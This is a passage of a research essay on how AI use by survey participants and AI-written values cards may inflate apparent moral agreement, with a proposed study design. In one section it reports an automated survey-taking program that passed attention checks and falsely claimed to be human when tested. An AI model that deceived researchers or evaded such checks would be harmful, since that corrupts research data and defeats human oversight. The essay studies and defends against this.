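The best direct evidence comes from the same 408 people, all weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Of these, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the members accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase over time, so at the 1% rate, roughly 5 of the 500 participants in the moral graph study might have had such help. The true rate may be higher, because most of the 408 also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see.

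Studies that ask people to write at length may attract more AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific in 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they apparently hadn't typed themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, in groups of about 50. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

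ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, in 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified.

Survey participants who submit answers written by the same few AI models can appear to share values even when they disagree. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when they described social groups. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that real participants usually include "some amount of snark". The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that even a modest share of AI-influenced answers can make extreme attitudes look rarer than they are.

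The personal stories that models invent also resemble one another. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found that fake answers from different participants shared a template, moving from background to a concrete struggle to an uplifting reflection. The astronomy story in the moral graph study follows much the same pattern. A participant who asked ChatGPT for a personal experience to give the interviewer could easily have ended up with a card about personal growth.

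The effect on apparent agreement depends on how many participants let a model answer for them. Suppose a share *q* do, and the model approves of every story. If the public is evenly divided, the yes rate is then 0.5 + 0.5*q*. Suppose also that two model-written interviews lead to the same values card 80% of the time, and any other pair 5% of the time. The chance that two participants get the same card is then 0.05 + 0.75*q*².

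| Share of participants who let a model answer | Yes rate in an evenly divided public | Chance that two participants get the same card |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| 34% | 67.0% | 13.7% |

The figure in the last row is probably far too high for Prolific, because it is based on the assumption that everyone who admits to using a model always uses one. At the lower rates, participants' own use of AI would explain little of the agreement in the moral graph study. The researchers' use of GPT-4 matters much more, because the model wrote every card and story.

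### Programs that take whole surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys without human help and gave it an invented age, education, income and political party for each run. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

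Opposite-worded questions would probably not expose such a program, because it answered them consistently on personality scales. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to support it, which amounts to an automated demand effect.

Westwood found that a model never endorsed two of the items on a scale measuring people's desire for chaos, whatever background it was given. Westwood thinks the model's safety training was partly responsible. A researcher who saw only the data might conclude that Americans of every age, class and party agree in rejecting chaos.

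Researchers disagree about how many AI agents are taking surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected automated respondents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than automated respondents did. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool. It also reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the tool.

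*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that the share of participants who failed its tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The wide range suggests that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair. The argument is less reassuring about the future, because Westwood used o4-mini, which newer models have far surpassed. Automated respondents are unlikely to explain a result from 2023, but anyone who repeats the moral graph study now will have to take that possibility seriously.

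### What 500 Americans can't show

Even a perfect random sample of Americans would not show how values differ between countries. Klingefjord and colleagues sampled only Americans because of the cost, and they caution that they don't yet know how well their process works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

The World Values Survey has long found that countries differ widely in how important people consider religion, whether they think abortion can be justified, and which qualities they want children to learn, such as obedience, independence or imagination. Two of the three questions in the moral graph study touch on these subjects. In countries where most parents put obedience first, participants might well reject the story in which curiosity replaces discipline.

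Klingefjord and colleagues would expect interviews to uncover more common ground than such surveys do. They may be right, and the agreement they found between Republicans and Democrats on divisive topics is some evidence for this. But Americans of both parties also share a legal system, a popular culture and a habit of treating moral choices as personal. The winning card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", fits that habit because it appeals to the individual's conscience. Someone who believes that parents or religious leaders should make such choices might find it no wiser than the card it beat.

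A US sample may miss some views that are common elsewhere. If the participants divided equally among the three questions, about 167 people discussed each one. A view held by 1 in 500 Americans would then have only a 28% chance of coming up in the interviews on a given question, even if it is common in Lagos or Abu Dhabi.

The other two projects don't fill this gap, because the Habermas Machine's participants lived in the UK and Collective Constitutional AI's were American, but Yudkowsky's proposal depends on what humanity as a whole would want.

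Interviewing people in more countries would help, but the interviewer could hide some of the differences. Xu and Malkin cite research finding that language models' writing leaned towards a Western style and lost cultural nuance. If the same model wrote the cards in Nigeria and Ohio, some of the agreement between the two places could come from the model.

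## A study that could separate shared values from these artifacts

To find out how much of an agreement rate reflects shared values, a researcher can keep the values the same and change how the survey asks about them. One study could combine reversed stories, a question that favours neither value, several restatements of the same view, and repeated surveys in different kinds of sample. Nobody appears to have run such a study, or to have tested values cards with reversed stories. Researchers have tried some of these methods, a few of them only on language models.

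A research team could pick ten pairs of cards from the moral graph, including the pair of discipline and curiosity. Participants would first write a few sentences about what matters to them in situations like the homework problem and rate each card's importance to them from 1 to 6. The team would need these answers to distinguish convergence from values that people already shared. It would then assign pairs to participants at random, whereas the moral graph study gave people stories close to their own card.

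### Telling each story in both directions

For each pair, a random half of the participants read a story in which the narrator moves from A to B, and the other half read one in which the narrator moves from B to A. Everyone answers the original question of whether the narrator became wiser.

Suppose that a share *y* say yes to any story. Among the others, a share *f* sincerely approve of the move from A to B, and a share *r* sincerely approve of the move from B to A. The two yes rates are

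*F* = *y* + (1 − *y*)*f*

*R* = *y* + (1 − *y*)*r*,

and subtracting the second from the first gives

*F* − *R* = (1 − *y*)(*f* − *r*).

Unless everyone is a yes-sayer, 1 − *y* is positive, so the sign of *F* − *R* shows which direction people favour. Yes-saying shrinks the gap but can't reverse it.

If 80% of participants approve of the move from discipline to curiosity and 35% approve of the reverse, the gap is 45 points and curiosity is the clear favourite. Had they all read both stories, between 45% and 65% would have approved only of the move to curiosity. If 80% still approve of that move but 70% approve of the reverse, the gap is 10 points. At least half would then have approved of both moves after reading both stories, and at most 30% only of the move to curiosity. A researcher who told only the discipline-to-curiosity story would see 80% in both cases and draw the same edge.

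It is tempting to use *F* + *R* − 1 to work out the share of yes-sayers, as with opposite-worded questions. The answer would be 15% in the first case and 50% in the second. But for stories, the full formula is

*F* + *R* − 1 = *y* + (1 − *y*)(*f* + *r* − 1),

which equals *y* only if *f* + *r* = 1. That holds if exactly one of the two moves can be a gain, so that everyone who sincerely rejects one approves of the other.

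Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, discuss a similar problem with statements about height. People of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". They can also truthfully accept both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", so the same honest person looks like a no-sayer on the first pair and a yes-sayer on the second.

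With the stories, the error depends on what participants mean by "wiser". Klingefjord and colleagues intend a technical sense, in which the wiser value replaces the other. In that sense, it is hard to see how both moves could be gains, but it may be that neither is, and *F* + *R* − 1 would then be too low. In the everyday sense, a disciplined person who discovers curiosity and a curious person who discovers discipline have both learned something, so the formula would count sincere approval of both moves as yes-saying. For example, if there are no yes-sayers, but half of the participants approve of both moves and the rest approve of exactly one, the formula still gives 50%.

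The team could estimate yes-saying separately by asking another random group whether the narrator of the same story became *less* wise. One change can't make a person both wiser and less wise overall, so if 70% say yes to "wiser" and 40% say yes to "less wise", at least 10% would say yes whichever question they were asked. The true share is higher if some people think the narrator became neither.

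Huang goes further with language models by varying the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), the labels on the answers and their order, in every combination. Some versions use neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no". The same design would work with people and show whether they favor the word "yes" or just the first answer on the list.

### What can go wrong with reversed questions

Questionnaire designers have long argued about reversed items, and some of their objections apply here. According to Elek and colleagues, people can get these items wrong by overlooking a "not", losing track of what it means to disagree with a negative, or failing to see the chosen word as an opposite. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* therefore recommend using reversed items sparingly, and warn especially about adding "not".

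*Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals* tested accuracy directly by having 150 business students read a description of a fictitious manager and then answer questions about the manager. The description contained the correct answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. Accuracy differed with the wording, and the researchers concluded that reversed items may do more harm than good.

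van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, reached a similar conclusion from 700 patients who answered 20 questions about fatigue. Half of the items described tiredness and half described fitness. The data give only weak support for the claim that reversal caused confusion, though. On average, 5.4% of patients gave sharply conflicting answers to two opposite statements about the same thing. For statements worded in the same direction about slightly different things, the average was 5.0%.

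Their logical objection is stronger. A yes-sayer will still say yes to a reversed item, so reversal doesn't prevent the bias. It can reveal the bias, but someone who agrees with both versions may instead have been inattentive or confused. This matters less for the proposed study, which would use reversal to measure bias across groups, not to classify individuals. Reversed stories contain no extra "not", but the "less wise" question is easier to misread, so the team should ask it of only one group and print "less" in bold.

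### Keeping the two stories equally persuasive

*F* − *R* is a fair measure only if the two stories are equally good. The team could give them the same length and the same number of benefits, and avoid pairing "the key to success" in one with the weaker "can lead to growth" in the other. It should also replace the context "When motivation is an issue" with a neutral one, such as "When a child avoids homework".

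Separate readers could then rate how clear and vivid each story is. These ratings wouldn't be enough on their own, because people may find a story better written when they like its ending. It would be safer to have several people and several language models write stories in both directions for each pair, so that no result depends on one unusually well-written story.

Lee and Feldman came closest to running this part of the study in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. They asked 803 Americans about someone "different from you in almost every way" who had changed. Some changes were morally good and others bad, and some were towards liberal views and others towards conservative ones. Participants said more often that a change reflected the person's true self when it was morally good or matched their own politics. The political effect was much larger than in the 2014 study they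 were repeating (0.35 compared with 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation an effect explains).

The true self isn't the same as wisdom, but the experiment shows that people don't approve of every change they read about, at least when its politics are obvious. It also shows why the team should calculate *F* − *R* separately for each party. If Democrats favour the move from A to B by 30 points and Republicans favour the reverse by 30 points, the overall gap is close to zero and hides the disagreement.

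Lee and Feldman also checked whether participants saw the moral and political direction of each change as intended, which the original study had assumed. The proposed study needs a similar check, such as asking participants which value the narrator now lives by.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by pushing a model first towards one option and then towards the other. Some models were easier to push in one direction, and some pushes backfired. Testing only one direction could not have shown how the two directions compare.

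### A question that leaves the choice open

Reversed stories keep the original question, which asks about one value at a time. Other groups would therefore answer a neutral question, "Which value, if either, is wiser here?" They would choose from A, B, both equally, neither, and "it depends", with A and B in random order.

Each pair of cards needs six randomly assigned groups. Two groups answer the original question, one about the story in each direction. Another two read the same stories but answer the neutral question. The fifth group reads both stories, in random order, before answering the neutral question, and the sixth sees only the two cards.

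| Comparison or group | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| A-to-B story against B-to-A story, original question | The direction people favour, whatever the amount of yes-saying |
| Original question against neutral question, same story | The pull of the yes/no wording |
| A-to-B story against B-to-A story, neutral question | How far a single story can sway people |
| Cards only, neutral question | What people think before anyone argues for either value |
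| Both stories, neutral question | What people think after hearing both sides |

Suppose that 40% of those who see only the cards choose curiosity and 30% choose discipline, a lead of 10 points. After the discipline-to-curiosity story, curiosity leads by 45 points, and after the reversed story, discipline leads by 25. A single story can shift the balance by 35 points in either direction, so an edge would mostly reflect which story GPT-4 happened to write. But if curiosity leads by 35 points among people who have read both stories, its lead has held up even after they read the case for discipline. That would support the hope of Klingefjord and colleagues that people learn from the reasoning in the stories.

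The team should compare these leads rather than the raw shares, because adding options lowers the share of every answer. A drop from 80% "yes" to 45% "curiosity" doesn't by itself show that the original wording misled anyone.

The group that sees only the cards has a precedent in research on wisdom. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019) had 160 students in Austria fill in a values questionnaire for themselves, then name the person they considered closest to ideally wise and fill it in again as that person would. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing students all thought that wise people care greatly about self-direction and the welfare of those close to them.

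Students on the left and right disagreed about tradition and about equality and justice for everyone, but less so when they described a wise person than when they described themselves. On a six-point scale, the gap on tradition fell from about 1.3 points to 0.8, and the gap on equality and justice fell from 1.4 to 1.1. People may therefore agree more about wisdom than about their own values even without a persuasive story, although much of the disagreement remains. Only 23 students were on the right, so the narrowing could be chance.

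Participants who see only the cards must not learn that anyone moved from one value to the other, or how others voted. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested advice against sacrificing one life to save five, and found that it influenced people even when ChatGPT gave no argument. An extra group could therefore read only one sentence, such as "Someone used to live by discipline and now lives by curiosity." If that sentence changes answers as much as the full story does, the reasons in the story aren't what persuades people.

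When people choose between two values, randomising the order keeps their tendency to pick the first answer from favouring one value overall, but careless choices still make the values look more evenly matched than they are. Offering only two options also forces people with no preference to pick one. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people's choices between two courses of action with their choices among four, where the added options included compromises. It randomised the order of the two original options, but it had only 31 participants across both experiments, so its design is more useful than its results.

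More options help, but people can also pick "it depends" to avoid thinking. The team could ask everyone who picks it to say what it depends on. Someone who writes nothing probably hasn't thought about the question. An answer like "on whether he's bored or just avoiding work" shows that a parent has thought about it, and supplies a context that could go on an edge of the moral graph.

### Restating the same view in several ways

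The stories and questions above use existing cards, so they can't show whether a card says what its author meant. For that, a chatbot would interview some of the participants, and the team would prepare several texts from each interview:

- a card from each of three language models made by different companies
- a restatement by a trained person in the same format
- a card with one deliberate change
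- a passage in the participant's own words

The deliberate change should resemble the mistakes that models make. It could leave out something the participant stressed, such as the condition that ChatGPT should encourage only Christians to follow their faith. Reversing the participant's view would be too obvious.

Each participant sees one of these texts, chosen at random, and says whether it represents them. People often accept altered versions of their own answers, as the choice blindness experiments found, so the approval rate for the models' cards is hard to interpret alone. Suppose participants reject a share *q* of the models' cards, a share *d* of the altered cards and a share *e* of the passages in their own words. If people reject all faithful texts at the rate *e* and all unfaithful ones at the rate *d*, the share of unfaithful cards is

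*u* = (*q* − *e*)/(*d* − *e*).

With *q* = 5%, *d* = 30% and *e* = 2%, about 11% of the models' cards are unfaithful. This estimate assumes that people catch the models' real mistakes as often as the deliberate ones. If the real mistakes are subtler, people will miss more of them and the true share will be higher. The team should tell participants afterwards which text it altered, because people sometimes adopt a view they have mistakenly defended.

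A second check uses readers, so it doesn't rely on participants noticing mistakes. Without knowing how the team produced a text, readers try to match it to one of four statements from the opening survey. One is by the same participant, and the other three are by people with similar opinions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If readers succeed 70% of the time with the human restatements but only 40% with the models' cards, the cards have lost details that distinguish people. The passages in participants' own words must come from the later interview, because readers could match an exact copy of the opening statement without understanding it.

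Some readers should share the participant's view. A secular reader might think a card about religious adherence fits any devout person, while an evangelical Christian reading another evangelical's card would look for the belief that other religions are false. If only like-minded readers notice what is missing, a general panel would overestimate how well the cards capture participants' views.

Finally, people on the other side of an issue say whether they endorse each text. Suppose 50% of them endorse a participant's own words, 60% endorse the human restatement and 85% endorse a model's card. Tidying the language might explain the first 10 points, but the other 25 come from something the models do differently. If readers can match the cards as well as they match the human restatements, the cards may make the participant's point in wording that opponents can accept. If they match the cards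 much less well, the extra agreement probably comes from what the cards leave out.

Using several models won't guarantee variety. On the platform that Low and colleagues studied, some users brought their own AI agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models. Those agents' opinions were about as similar to one another as the opinions of the platform's own agents. So if cards from three companies' models agree, they may share a bias, which makes the human restatements the more important comparison.

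People who restate others' views aren't neutral either. A liberal might unintentionally soften a conservative's statement. The team can randomly assign people with different politics to do the restating and measure how much the results depend on who did it, but it can't produce a paraphrase without any slant. Even participants' own words partly reflect the questions they were answering.

### Asking again weeks later

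Participants answer the neutral question before reading any story, again right after reading, and a third time at least four weeks later. The team can leave out the first round for a random group to see whether it affects later answers.

Someone who gives a stable answer in the last survey may have adopted that value during the chat. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested chatbots that argued for stricter or more lenient moral judgements. In the control condition, average ratings barely changed, at 5.40 both before and straight after the conversation and 5.37 at the follow-up. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, judgements became considerably more lenient, and the change lasted for up to two weeks. The groups were small, with 47 people in the leniency condition. Still, if a chat can have a lasting effect, only an answer given beforehand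 can show what the participant used to think.

Reversed stories help here too. If people who read the discipline-to-curiosity story still favour curiosity a month later, and people who read the reverse still favour discipline, the stories have had a lasting effect in both directions. With convergence, the two groups might instead disagree straight after reading and then both come to favour curiosity as they think about it or try it with their own children.

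Long gaps between surveys are feasible on online panels. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about their own values and, ten weeks later, about other people's. But some participants won't come back, and those who do may be more cooperative than those who don't. The team can check this by comparing the two groups' answers to the first survey.

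### What centring removes from ratings

The opening survey asks how important each card is, and some participants will rate everything highly. Researchers who use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires often correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose one participant rates four cards 6, 6, 5 and 6, and another rates them 3, 3, 2 and 3. After centring, both have scores of 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and 0.25.

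*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) quotes Schwartz's reason for centring ratings: trade-offs between values influence what people do, so their relative importance is what matters. If yes-saying adds the same amount to every rating, centring removes it completely. Centring works less well for people who would go above 6 if the scale allowed it.

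The two participants may really differ, however, because the second may not care much about any of these values. Borg and Bardi argue that a person's average partly shows how far values guide that person's life. In five samples, the average was almost identical to the main dimension along which people's ratings differed, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites Borg and Bardi's finding that people with higher averages report greater well-being, and gives this as one reason not to centre.

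Centring the ratings affects comparisons between countries. In Elster and colleagues' samples, Americans gave benevolence an average of 5.06 out of 6 and Chinese participants gave it 4.52, a difference of 0.54. But the Chinese participants' ratings were also a little lower across all ten values, and after centring, the difference in benevolence is 0.37. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the 0.17 that centring removed came from a habit of answering or a real difference in how much people cared.

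The study team should report both versions and rely mainly on results that appear in both. Centring also can't show that a group cares strongly about all ten values, because each person's centred scores always average zero.

### How many people, and from where

To detect a gap between *F* and *R*, each of the two groups needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*F*(1 − *F*) + *R*(1 − *R*)]/(*F* − *R*)²

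participants. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For yes rates of 80% and 70%, *n* is about 290, or 580 for both directions. If opinion is close to evenly divided, with yes rates of 55% and 45%, the total rises to about 780.

The moral graph study had about 15 votes per edge. Splitting them between two directions would leave seven or eight in each, enough to detect only a gap of roughly 70 points or more. Yes-saying shrinks the gap, so the team would need more people to detect it. With 14.7% yes-sayers, a sincere gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, which takes about 37% more people to detect.

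The study uses ten pairs because testing all 100 edges would be very expensive. With six groups of 300 for each pair, it needs 18,000 judgements, or 3,000 people if each participant judges six different pairs. Detecting that *F* − *R* is 10 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans on a single pair would take roughly 3,100 judgements, about four times as many as for the gap itself. The team could instead compare the parties' average gaps across the ten pairs, but opposite differences on two pairs might then cancel out.

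More participants can't make up for too few stories. Suppose equally fair stories about the same move differ in their yes rates by a standard deviation of 8 points, only because some are more charming. With four stories in each direction, this alone gives *F* − *R* a margin of error of about 11 points, even with a million participants. With 16 stories in each direction, the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

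The team should run the full study on an opt-in panel, where answers are cheap, and a smaller version on a probability-based panel. The smaller version could keep just the two groups that answer the original question and the group that sees only the cards, which would require 9,000 judgements from 1,500 people. Both panels should use the same questions in the same month, so that any difference in the results comes from who answered.

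The smaller version should also run in at least two other countries, ideally including one where most parents put obedience first. Local writers should write the stories, because a translated American story would contain American assumptions, and the local word for "wise" may suggest old age or religious learning more than the English word does.

### What different results would mean

Before collecting data, the team should publish what it will count as agreement. One possible rule requires *F* − *R* to be at least 20 points in each party, and the same value to lead when people have read both stories. The 20-point threshold is a judgement, but choosing it beforehand prevents the researchers from adjusting it to suit the results.

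Some pairs may show real conflict, with each group favouring its own value even after hearing the other side. Klingefjord and colleagues expect this on questions about who wins and who loses, for which they suggest separate personalised models or a vote. Different pairs will probably produce different patterns, and several of those below could appear together.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
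| *F* is far above *R* in both parties, and B leads among people who saw only the cards | People already shared the view that B is wiser |
| Opinion is divided at first, but people who started from A and from B both favour B after reading both stories, and still do weeks later | Convergence |
| *F* and *R* are both high, and many people answer "both" or "it depends" to the neutral question | People sincerely see something to learn in each move, so an arrow in one direction misrepresents them |
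| *F* and *R* are both high, and many people say yes to both "wiser" and "less wise" | Yes-saying or careless answers |
| Each story moves people towards its own ending, and neither value leads among people who read both | The stories persuade people, and the arrow depends on which one they read |
| *F* is above *R* in one party and below it in the other | A real disagreement, which the combined agreement rate hides |
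| Opponents endorse the models' cards much more than the human restatements, and readers can't match the cards to their authors | The models' paraphrases create much of the agreement |
| Opponents endorse the models' cards, and readers match them as well as the human restatements | The cards express values that opponents can accept, without losing what the authors meant |
| The opt-in panel shows agreement but the probability-based panel doesn't | The agreement depends on who signs up for surveys |
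| Agreement appears on both American panels but not in other countries | A value that Americans share, but not evidence of what humanity would want |
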